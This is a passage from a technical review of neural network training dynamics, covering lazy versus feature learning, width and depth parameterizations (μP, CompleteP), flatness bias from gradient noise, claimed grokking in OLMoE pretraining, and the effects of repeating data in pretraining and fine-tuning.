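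A real network can still become lazy if it is wide enough. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, trained networks on small image datasets with a standard initialization, cross-entropy and Adam. Feature learning disappeared above a certain width, which was less than a tenth of the width of a typical large language model. The threshold may be very different for text than for these simple image tasks, so the result doesn't show that language models are lazy.

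### What the maximal-update parameterization is for

The maximal-update parameterization, or μP, is a set of scaling rules that keep feature learning steady as a network gets wider. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that the typical size of a hidden vector's entries, and of their change at each training step, should not depend on the width, and that each weight matrix should contribute as much as possible to that change.

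For Adam, this determines how the learning rate $\eta$ depends on the width $n$. One step changes each of the $n$ weights feeding a hidden unit by roughly $\eta$. If these changes align with the unit's inputs, their effects add up to about $n\eta$, so $\eta$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

The practical purpose is to let developers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for AdamW in which a hidden layer 16 times as wide gets a sixteenth of the learning rate and 16 times the weight decay. The product of the two stays the same, and so does the decay timescale.

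μP makes a lazy start unlikely, but it guarantees less about the rest of the run. Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, cite a 2025 study by Kosson and colleagues, which found that the alignment μP assumes between updates and inputs holds only briefly at the start of large practical runs. For most of training, weight decay is what keeps feature changes similar across widths.

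### Depth and the CompleteP argument

In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to a running vector $h$. Some parameterizations multiply that output by a factor that depends on the number of layers $L$:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+L^{-\alpha}F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not the output scale of earlier sections. At the start of training, the outputs of the $L$ blocks are roughly independent, so together they add a variance of about $L\cdot L^{-2\alpha}$. This stays bounded as the network gets deeper only if $\alpha$ is at least 1/2. Dey and colleagues consider values of $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1.

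They explain the difference between these values with a toy block that multiplies its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the whole network is to change by a constant amount per step, each of its $L$ blocks should contribute about $1/L$, which requires each weight to change by about $L^{\alpha-1}$. The resulting change in the block's output is

$$L^{-\alpha}\big(w_2\,\Delta w_1+w_1\,\Delta w_2+\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\big)\,h.$$

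The first two terms are linear in the weight changes and have size $L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{\alpha-1}=L^{-1}$. The last term is nonlinear and has size $L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{2(\alpha-1)}=L^{\alpha-2}$. The ratio of nonlinear to linear change is therefore $L^{\alpha-1}$.

At $\alpha=1$ the ratio does not depend on depth. At $\alpha=1/2$ it is proportional to $1/\sqrt L$, so going from 4 to 64 layers cuts it by a factor of 4. Only $\alpha=1$ keeps every block nonlinear in its weights at any depth. Dey and colleagues call this property complete feature learning and name the resulting parameterization CompleteP. Zheng and colleagues reach the same scaling with a different argument. A block with a single weight matrix has no product of two weight changes, so a factor of $1/\sqrt L$ is acceptable, but transformer blocks contain several matrices and need $1/L$.

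This kind of laziness is a property of a layer at a given scale, not a phase of training. Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy if the difference at initialization between its actual and linearized change becomes negligible as width and depth go to infinity. A 64-layer model with $\alpha=1/2$ is closer to linear than a 4-layer one, but the derivation doesn't identify a point in training when this would stop being true. When $\alpha=1/2$, the network's features (its hidden vectors) still change by a constant amount, and only each block's response to its own weights becomes linear.

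Weight changes also accumulate during training, and the nonlinear part grows with them. If every step moved the weights in the same direction, the 64-layer toy model with $\alpha=1/2$ would take four times as many steps as the 4-layer one to reach the same ratio. Depth can therefore delay nonlinear learning, but this delay does not depend on whether the model has already fitted its data, whereas a late switch would.

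### What avoiding laziness gains

Dey and colleagues tuned their settings on two-layer models and transferred them to deeper language models. CompleteP had the lowest validation loss in each of these comparisons (the parameter counts leave out embeddings):

| Model | Tokens per parameter | μP, no depth factor | α = 1/2 | α = 1 (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 32 layers | 20 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
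| 1.5 billion parameters, 179 layers | 20 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| 300 million parameters, 24 layers | 200 | 2.451 | 2.455 | 2.443 |
| 300 million parameters, 125 layers | 200 | 2.537 | 2.534 | 2.497 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the compute relative to μP at 32 layers, the best shape, and 34.4% at 179 layers.

These gains do not isolate the effect of laziness, because some of the deficit at $\alpha=1/2$ could come from settings that do not suit the model's depth. Dey and colleagues give this explanation for μP's growing disadvantage in deep models.

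Pot and colleagues provide a better comparison in their extension of CompleteP to Scion, a spectral optimizer related to Muon. With Scion, the best learning rate transferred across depth at both $\alpha=1/2$ and $\alpha=1$. When they used the best learning rate at each depth for a small GPT-style model, only $\alpha=1$ gave a consistently lower loss as depth increased. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference, although the comparison used only one random seed.

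Dey and colleagues also measured how far their toy model was from its linear approximation, and Pot and colleagues did the same for a small residual network trained on handwritten digits. At $\alpha=1/2$, both networks approached the linear approximation at the predicted rate of $1/\sqrt L$. Without a depth factor, as in the standard parameterization, the networks diverged at large depth instead of becoming lazy. Neither group repeated this measurement on a language model.

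### When the features change

The best measurements of kernel change over time come from image models, in which the kernel changes fastest at the start of training. Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked "kernel velocity", the rate at which the tangent kernel changes, ignoring changes in its overall size. According to *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), the velocity was high for the first few epochs and then dropped rapidly, after which training was approximately linear. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) also found a sharp early change, in which a few directions came to dominate the tangent features. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that, in a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs, the kernel on ten fixed training points settled within 50 to 200 epochs.

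This order, rich first and nearly lazy afterwards, is the reverse of that in the grokking theory. A late switch in such a network would need a second burst of kernel change. The kernel's overall size is a poor sign of such a burst because it can grow throughout training, as it did in Nikolaou and colleagues' experiments.

For language models, there seems to be no published record of the tangent kernel or the linearization error across the checkpoints of a large pretraining run. The obstacle isn't the calculation itself, at least for small models. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) computes how the tangent kernel of the hidden states acts, without storing the full matrix, for pretrained Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. (Pythia is a family of open models from EleutherAI with many saved checkpoints.)

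The closest substitute is a record of the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracks these values in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the normalized singular values changed by up to about 0.01 per step during the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change then dropped to about 0.0001 per step, although the weights were still far from their final values.

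Features can change while singular values stay the same. A matrix that doubles only the first coordinate has the same singular values as one that doubles only the second. Zhang and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare each matrix's singular values with their final values. This measure is high even for quite different spectra. For example, it is 0.87 between a flat spectrum and one that falls linearly to zero.

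The singular values change less later in training partly because the relative steps are smaller. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 10, the change in the singular values dropped immediately. Their theorem bounds this change in proportion to the effective learning rate. A second theorem links the smaller changes to slow progress on the loss, but it assumes that the model already ranks the correct label first at every position, which a language model in pretraining does not do.

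Changes in direction also seem to be concentrated early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the main directions of the output matrix in Pythia and finds that the ten most important moved most between steps 128 and 512, within the first 0.4% of a 143,000-step run. The paper also examines an anomaly at step 116,000 in the one-billion-parameter model. An isolated anomaly in one model is a reason to look at neighbouring checkpoints, but it is not evidence of a switch.

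Some changes come later:

- *Diffract* (2026) reports that weight norms peaked at around 100 billion tokens of pretraining, when some layers also began to have a much lower effective rank than the others. A falling learning rate combined with weight decay could produce such a peak in the norms.
- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined a middle layer in Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Only the top singular directions aligned, and they did so much later in the largest model.
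- *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found three phases in the hidden vectors of Pythia and OLMo-2, an earlier family from the Allen Institute. *Logic Before Language* (2026) lists them as warm-up, "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". In the second phase the vectors spread over more dimensions, and in the third they concentrate in fewer.

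The indirect evidence therefore suggests a burst of feature learning within the first few hundred to few thousand steps, followed by slower reorganization. If so, a whole language model is unlikely to stay lazy from initialization until late in pretraining. Weight decay makes this even less likely. By the earlier estimate, it removes almost all of the smaller Olmo 3 model's starting weights, so a linear approximation around them should describe the final model poorly.

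Models may still depart from a nearly linear phase late within pretraining, or undergo late feature learning that affects only a few layers or a rare skill. Averages over whole matrices could miss either one. Researchers could look for both by applying the kernel and linearization tests to the public Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints and reporting results separately for common and rare skills.

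## Late improvement at an unchanged pretraining loss

A language model's loss can level off while its features keep changing, because many different features support the same predictions. Several studies report that models continue to improve at downstream tasks after this point. These reports are the closest thing to direct evidence of late switches in pretraining, though some are much weaker than they first appear.

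### Equal loss, different features

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied masked language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They generated text from a probabilistic grammar, which builds each sentence as a random tree, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly (3.196 nats). They trained transformers of different sizes to nearly the same loss, between 3.204 and 3.208, then froze them and trained a linear classifier on their internal vectors to identify symbols in the trees. On one of these tasks, Task B, accuracy rose from 40.4% with 9 million parameters to 50.5% with 950 million.

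The training method also mattered. The first three rows of the table cover the grammar, and the last three cover BookCorpus, a collection of novels. QNLI and SST-2 are standard tests of language understanding.

| Training method | Pretraining loss | Task A or QNLI | Task B or SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |
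| AdamW with dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 84.4% | 90.8% |
| The same without dropout or weight decay | 1.85 | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| The same without either, plus sharpness-aware minimization | 1.89 | 84.4% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training added a second objective that made the features worse for downstream use but left the pretraining loss almost unchanged. The look-up table, a hypothetical model whose only features are the true probabilities of the hidden tokens, has the lowest possible loss and the worst downstream accuracy. Ordinary training could in principle have reached solutions as poor as these, so Liu and colleagues conclude that it has an implicit bias towards better ones. Equal losses therefore don't guarantee equally useful features, but the comparison doesn't show when in training the bias acts.

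The BookCorpus runs are closer to practice. A model with 330 million parameters trained without dropout and weight decay reached the same validation loss as with them, but scored lower on QNLI and SST-2. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, restored the QNLI score and reversed nearly half of the drop on SST-2. However, dropout and weight decay are explicit additions to training, so their effect is not purely an implicit bias. Removing them also widened the gap between the losses on training text and new text to 0.13, which suggests the run repeated its data.

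The changes over time are the most direct evidence on late switches. After the loss had converged, downstream accuracy rose by 1.6% in a 235-million-parameter transformer trained on the grammar, and by 4.0% in a recurrent network trained on another kind of synthetic text. On real web text, the accuracy of a 25-million-parameter model on SST-2 rose by 1.25% between steps 400,000 and 1.4 million. The synthetic results are more convincing because the researchers knew the lowest possible loss and could see that the models had almost reached it. Models trained on real text typically stay above their lowest possible loss, so ordinary learning could explain the gain on web text.

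### How noise at the floor favours flat solutions

Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to gradient noise, which fades when a network interpolates a fixed dataset but persists at the loss floor. In the earlier example of a token with 90% probability, the opposing pushes of 0.1 and 0.9 on the logit gap cancel on average, but their variance is $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$.

The curvature of the loss along the same gap is $0.9\times0.1$, which is also 0.09. The two agree in general. For any model that predicts the true probabilities, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

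$$\Sigma(\theta)=\nabla^2L(\theta).$$

The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the total curvature. A solution with a small trace is flat, so small random changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

A model with two weights shows how the noise can move the weights towards a flat solution. Suppose the logit gap is the product $uv$. Any pair with $uv=2.2$ predicts the 90% token perfectly, but the trace is $0.09(u^2+v^2)$. This is 9.0 for $u=10$ and $v=0.22$, and only 0.4 when both weights are 1.48. If an example pushes on the gap with error $\delta$, a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes $u$ by $-\eta\delta v$ and $v$ by $-\eta\delta u$, so that

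$$u^2-v^2\;\;\text{becomes}\;\;(u^2-v^2)(1-\eta^2\delta^2).$$

In a stable run, every nonzero error brings the two weights closer to equal size, whether it is positive or negative. With $\eta=0.01$ and an average $\delta^2$ of 0.09, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of $e$ about every 111,000 steps, while the average prediction hardly changes.

The theorem extends this to networks with many weights. It assumes a smooth, connected set of solutions that all reach the floor, and it starts training from one of them with a new sample at every step. As the learning rate approaches zero, SGD with batch size $B$ then follows

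$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla_\Gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2L(\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient along the set of solutions and one unit of $t$ is $1/\eta^2$ steps. The weights move towards flatter solutions without any change in the loss.

This bias does not require interpolation or repeated data, so it avoids two of the main obstacles to a late switch in pretraining. But it is slow, and at the same learning rate a batch of 512 examples would need 512 times as many steps as a batch of one. The theorem also assumes that the model starts at the exact loss floor, which large language models do not reach, and it covers plain SGD, whereas most of the experiments used AdamW.

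The two-weight example also suggests that the change need not be a switch. Its equation holds even before the model has fitted the data, when the errors are larger, so the weights start to balance from the first step. The drift is easier to see once the loss is flat, but the same bias has been acting throughout. Measurements from the 235-million-parameter SGD run look similar. The trace fell from 22.8 to 9.95 over the first three of eleven measurements, then slowly to 7.8, with no sudden late drop.

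Weight decay could produce the same drift. Liu and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 with AdamW. In the example, that value would shrink the imbalance by a factor of $e$ in about 5,000 steps, far faster than the noise does. Separating the two causes therefore requires a run with noise but no decay.

### Does flatness explain the better features?

The trace ranked the grammar models by downstream accuracy much better than their loss did. Adversarial training, for example, more than doubled the trace, from 8.0 to 19.3. On BookCorpus, removing dropout and weight decay raised the trace by about 40%. The ranking is imperfect, since the model trained with sharpness-aware minimization had a lower trace than the standard one (22.2 against 24.6) but scored slightly lower on SST-2.

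Liu and colleagues prove a direct link between flatness and downstream performance in one small case. A one-layer transformer fills in a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can do so with two units that count the difference between left and right brackets, or with many random units whose errors cancel. Cancellation between units raises the trace, so the flattest solution uses the two counting units. A classifier trained on this solution's features can solve a related task, counting the imbalance in random strings. They use the squared loss and do not prove that training finds this solution.

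Later work gives mixed support. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the idea on fine-tuned models, using the trace of the Fisher matrix, which equals the Hessian at the floor. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size lowered the trace, as the theory predicts. But among models with the same loss, the trace did not reliably predict which performed better, and the direction of the relationship varied. This is strong evidence against using flatness as a general measure of quality, although the link could still hold in pretraining. *Nexus* (2026) also reports better downstream results at the same pretraining loss, in models that predict the next token, but attributes them to minima being closer together rather than flatter.

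Even a falling trace does not prove that training seeks flatness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) points out that the starting weights can have any level of sharpness. If all solutions had the same sharpness, whether a run became flatter or sharper would depend only on its starting sharpness. The paper therefore argues for comparing solutions of different sharpness that all reach the minimum loss.

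### Batch noise in a single pass

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found no such benefit from noise in single-epoch training. They trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on C4, a large collection of web text, using different batch sizes, since smaller batches make the gradient noisier. When the model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 100 million tokens, small batches were worse at first but eventually gave a lower test loss. When every batch contained new text, large batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. Small batches still saved computation, because each step processed less text.

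The researchers then changed the noise during training by increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the run. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the same curve as a run that had used the large batch from the start, shifted in time. Reducing the batch size had the opposite effect. From this, Vyas and colleagues conjecture that runs with different batch sizes follow roughly the same route, a "golden path", and that noise affects only how far along it they get and how much they wobble.

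They also compared the probabilities the models gave to each token, because models with the same loss curve could still make different predictions. After the batch size increased, the difference between the model and one trained with large batches was no larger than the difference between two large-batch models with different random seeds. This comparison at equal loss is the best evidence that batch noise had not led the model to a different solution.

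This result is compatible with the findings on masked models, because Vyas and colleagues compared losses and predictions, while Liu and colleagues compared downstream accuracy at equal loss. In the two-weight example, the sharp and flat solutions give identical predictions, so no comparison of probabilities could distinguish them. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off that fits both results, in which large noise tends to lead to wide basins in the loss and small noise to deeper ones.

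The runs also cover different stages of training. When the batch size changed, GPT-2-small had trained on about 380 million tokens, or three per parameter, and its loss was still falling. The theorem on flat solutions describes a slow drift after the loss has reached its minimum. The 4,800-step run on web text therefore provides little evidence about that drift, although its lack of weight decay makes it a clean test of the effect of noise.

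An experiment could combine the two approaches. Researchers would train next-token models without weight decay for a single pass over synthetic text with a known loss floor, using small batches for some models and large batches for others. Once the losses had levelled off, they would switch all the models to the same batch size and compare checkpoints with equal loss. If batch noise improves features, the models that started with small batches should have a lower trace and higher downstream accuracy across several seeds. If the common path extends to features, these differences should be no larger than those between seeds. Regular checkpoints would show whether any advantage appeared late or grew from the start.

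### The OLMoE study

Li and colleagues make the most direct claim of grokking in pretraining. They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They used 10,000 training samples each from mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

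A training sample counts as "memorized" from the first checkpoint at which its average loss is, and remains, below a threshold and within 0.05 nats of its final value. Li and colleagues chose a threshold for each domain so that 20% to 25% of the samples would qualify before the end of training. In a robustness check for chemistry, they used thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 nats, which correspond to typical token probabilities of only 22% to 14%. They also acknowledge that a sample's loss may settle before the model has trained on it. A "memorized" sample therefore has a fairly low and stable loss, but the model has not necessarily stored its text.

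To test generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions. They counted a test question as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model answered it incorrectly at most once. They grouped the training samples by when they were memorized and the questions by when they were learned. An algorithm then paired each group of samples with one group of questions, making the paired texts as similar in meaning as possible.

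In four pairs from mathematics, test accuracy jumped well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for groups memorized later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because different parts of the data grok at different times. *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the version published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, still claims to be the first study of grokking in practical language model pretraining.

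### Can the grouping create the delay?

The grouping largely determines the shape of the curves. Training samples are grouped by the checkpoint after which their loss stays flat, so each group's average loss is flat after that checkpoint. Questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which the model starts answering them reliably, so each group's accuracy jumps there. Both patterns would appear even if the model improved smoothly and the sample and question groups were unrelated.

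Random pairing can also produce delays. Suppose each of the ten checkpoints has one training group and one test group, and every group has a partner. The delays then add up to zero, so any positive delays are offset by negative ones. But Li and colleagues focus on groups memorized early, because these leave more checkpoints to observe. Few checkpoints come before these groups are memorized, so their delays are more likely to be positive. If the four earliest groups had random partners, all four delays would be positive about 26% of the time.

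The increasing delays are harder to explain by chance. Random pairing tends to give later groups shorter delays, because fewer checkpoints remain. Only about one in 340 random pairings would give the four earliest groups positive delays in increasing order. The real odds are less clear, since the published pairs may be a selection from a larger set. Ordinary learning could also produce this pattern if the loss on harder text settles later and the related questions take even longer to learn.

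The length of the delay also depends on the thresholds. With a looser loss threshold, samples count as memorized earlier, so the measured delay is longer even if the model is unchanged. The model can also improve within the allowance of 0.05 nats. Over a text of 500 tokens, this is 25 nats, enough for the model to go from a probability of 1% to near certainty on five tokens. If those tokens were the results of calculations, a nearly flat average loss would hide a large improvement in mathematics.

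A permutation test would show how much of the delay comes from the grouping. Researchers could shuffle the pairs within a domain many times and check whether similar texts have different delays from random ones. Better still, they could group the data by topic before looking at any checkpoint.

The evidence from inside the model does not depend on the test groups. Li and colleagues recorded which experts each sample used in each layer. After the loss settled, related samples used increasingly similar sequences of experts, especially in the early layers, although the last layer became more varied. Pairs of one mathematics sample and one code sample showed no such trend, which is evidence against a general change in how the router spreads its load. These results are good evidence that the model's internal organization kept changing. But the model was still training on new text, so the results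 do not show that a new implicit bias caused the change.

The strong correlations between these routing measures and test accuracy are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. For mathematics, the reported rank correlation has a magnitude of 0.9487, which is what just four checkpoints in perfect order apart from one tie would give. Over so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily with time will correlate strongly.

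The accompanying theory bounds the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model with a fixed router and experts in the lazy regime. It does not explain how a switch would happen either, because OLMoE's router changes during training and a switch to feature learning would mean leaving the lazy regime.

### Stages while the loss is still falling

The three phases of the hidden vectors in Pythia and OLMo-2, described in the previous section, are another possible sign of a late change. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* measures how many dimensions the vectors effectively use, with

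$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$. Two directions with equal variance give 2, while a 90 to 10 split gives 1.38. This number collapses while the learning rate is warming up, then grows two- to threefold, and later falls again.

During the expansion phase, the model's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rises mostly during the later compression phase, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improves in both. The sharp rise on TriviaQA resembles grokking, but the loss falls almost continuously throughout. The larger OLMo-2 model also goes through further expansion and compression late in training, which does not fit a single switch from one solution to another.

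A toy model produces the phases without any change of bias. It consists of linear features and a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The phases appear if some tokens are much more common than others and the features have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The model first separates the common tokens, then spreads its vectors out as its predictions of them become more confident. When it later learns the rare tokens, it has to reuse the dominant directions, and the effective number of dimensions falls. If either condition is missing, that number grows and levels off. The researchers describe their findings in real models as primarily correlational, so the toy model is only a possible explanation.

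Similar stages appear in the predictions themselves. An n-gram model predicts a word from the previous $n-1$ words, so a 1-gram model knows only how common each word is. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of language models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to n-gram models. Early in training, the language models' predictions were closest to those of 1-grams. They were then closest to 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams, while moving away from the shorter ones.

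Each of these steps can lower the loss. Suppose "Francisco" is one in every 50,000 words but follows "San" 30% of the time. A model that predicts from word frequencies alone has a loss of 10.8 nats on "Francisco" after "San". Learning the two-word pattern cuts this to 1.2. The improvement comes late only because the model learns the simpler pattern first. The loss on the word falls at the same time, which does not happen in a late switch.

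Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The fit was closest while word frequency dominated. The fit then worsened, most in the largest models, which had begun to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models had begun to use more complex cues.

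The stages occurred in the same order in transformers and in two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. When small models of all three kinds saw the same text in the same order, their predictions had correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the order of the stages may come mainly from the task of predicting the next word. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, when the switch happens depends on the weight decay and the scale of the initial weights. Varying those two settings while keeping the text the same would be a direct way to tell a late switch from staged learning.

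## Repeating the data: long pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A model that trains on the same text many times can fit it, which removes the main obstacle to a late switch in single-epoch pretraining. Developers repeat data in pretraining when good text runs short, and in supervised fine-tuning, where they may have only a few thousand example answers. In both settings, researchers have found models that improve at useful tasks while their loss on new text gets worse. This resembles grokking, but it would be a late switch only if the improvement came after the model had fitted its training set.

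### Ninety-six passes over a billion tokens

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* compares one pass over 96 billion tokens with 96 passes over one billion. The researchers trained an ordinary language model and a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions in a text. Both had a billion parameters, and each was trained with and without weight decay.

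In the single pass, weight decay helped neither model, and both converged faster without it. Over 96 passes, the ordinary model without decay ended with a much higher validation loss and much worse scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The diffusion model did nearly as well without decay as with it.

The repeated run of the ordinary model is a candidate for a late switch. By most earlier capacity estimates, a billion parameters are enough to memorize a billion tokens. One pass took about 1,900 steps and the whole run about 183,000. With a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and an assumed weight decay of 0.1, the run lasted up to 3.7 decay timescales, while Lyu and colleagues' modular-addition network needed only two to switch.

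The outcome does not suggest a helpful max-margin drift. The model trained without weight decay grew larger weights, as the drift requires, but it did worse. A harmful late switch is possible, as in misgrokking, but ordinary overfitting is a simpler explanation. Overfitting starts while the model is still memorizing the training text, whereas a late switch starts after it has finished. Distinguishing them would therefore take more than final scores, but it could be done by measuring benchmark performance and the share of training tokens the model ranks first at each checkpoint.

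Rounding could also cause a late decline. In bfloat16, neighbouring values above 128 are at least 1 apart, so logits of 130.2 and 130.4 both become 130. The researchers warn that growing weights can harm a model in this way. In theory, multiplying every logit by the same positive factor leaves the model's top choice unchanged, but with rounding it can create ties. If a run without weight decay shows a late decline, it is therefore worth repeating the evaluation, and ideally the last part of the training, with 32-bit numbers.

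The diffusion model's robustness provides little evidence about late switches. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same problem twice. Repeating a text 96 times is closer to training on 96 variations of it, which gives the model much less opportunity to interpolate.

The same paper fits a formula to more than 20,000 runs of diffusion models that varied in size, amount of text and number of passes over it. The validation loss usually fell and then rose with more passes. Larger models began to overfit sooner, while more text delayed overfitting. For a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion tokens, the formula predicts that the loss will start to rise after 260 passes, although the researchers found that it tends to overestimate this number.

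A few of the longest runs showed double descent, in which the loss rises and then falls again. The researchers assumed a single descent and left the second out of their fit. That makes sense for a scaling law, but a search for late switches should include second falls in the loss on unchanged data. The researchers kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up so that they could collect results for different numbers of passes from the same run. The constant rate also rules out a falling learning rate as the cause of the second fall. Double descent can also appear when researchers compare models of different sizes, and that would not be a late switch. A second fall within one run would be a good case for part two of the earlier check.

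### Better scores at a higher validation loss

The same group reported in 2025 that benchmark scores can keep improving after the validation loss has started to rise. The two measures can diverge because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability, while the loss also depends on how high that probability is.

Suppose a model answers questions with two options and always separates the two scores by the same gap $g$. If it prefers the right answer 80% of the time, its average loss is

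$$0.8\log(1+e^{-g})+0.2\log(1+e^{g}).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is 1.39. If the gap grows to 5 and nothing else changes, the loss doubles to 1.01. If the model also improves to 85% correct, the loss is 0.76, still well above 0.50. Validation loss can therefore rise even when accuracy improves.

Growing weights alone can widen the average gap between right and wrong answers, so a wider gap doesn't by itself show progress. In the example, the average gap rises from 0.83 to 3.0 when $g$ goes from 1.39 to 5, even though the model still gets exactly the same questions right. To detect max-margin drift, an investigator has to divide out the scale, for example with the cosine margin described earlier, and check whether any of the model's answers change.

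Soudry and colleagues' image classifier showed the same divergence on a small scale. The ordinary language model in the 96-pass experiment did not, because removing weight decay worsened both its loss and its benchmark scores. Repetition can therefore help or harm, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the amount of regularization, which is consistent with the earlier finding that more repetition requires stronger weight decay.

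### Many passes over a few answers

Fine-tuning provides a more direct test because researchers can measure exactly when the model has fitted its data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models: Olmo3-7B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with eight and four billion parameters. They used example answers from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which contained long chains of reasoning and ran up to 10,000 tokens.

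Each update used one answer, so the largest budget of 51,200 updates allowed one pass over 51,200 answers, 32 passes over 1,600, or 128 passes over 400. Each smaller set was part of the next larger one. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass and kept it for the other runs, which should favour the single pass. They used no weight decay.

The test questions came from the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 answers, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200.

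The next table shows the average accuracy on these benchmarks and, under "fitted", the share of training tokens that the model ranked first. The researchers measured this share on 200 training answers.

| Passes | Answers | Olmo3-7B fitted | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-8B fitted | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-4B fitted | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 15.0% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
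| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% | 79.4% | 18.9% | 81.5% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 84.2% | 25.4% | 88.5% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 91.6% | 33.4% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 100.0% | 36.2% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 100.0% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

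The gains come too early for a late switch. If max-margin drift caused them, accuracy should keep rising after the model has fitted every training token. But Olmo3-7B gains 21 points by 16 passes and then stays between 38% and 39%. Qwen3-8B also peaks at 16 passes. Qwen3-4B peaks at eight, when it still fails to rank about 4% of its training tokens first. Accuracy then falls steadily for both Qwen3 models.

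This is good evidence that a late switch did not cause the improvement, but weaker evidence that nothing happened after the fit. Each row of the table is a separate run with its own learning rate schedule, and the number of answers halves from one row to the next. The extra passes could have helped Olmo3-7B as much as the loss of training data hurt it, leaving its accuracy unchanged.

In another of the group's experiments, more passes over the same dataset improved accuracy. The group trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. With 1,600 solutions, going from four passes to 16 raised accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%. With 800 solutions, going from eight passes to 32 raised it from 25.4% to 30.1%.

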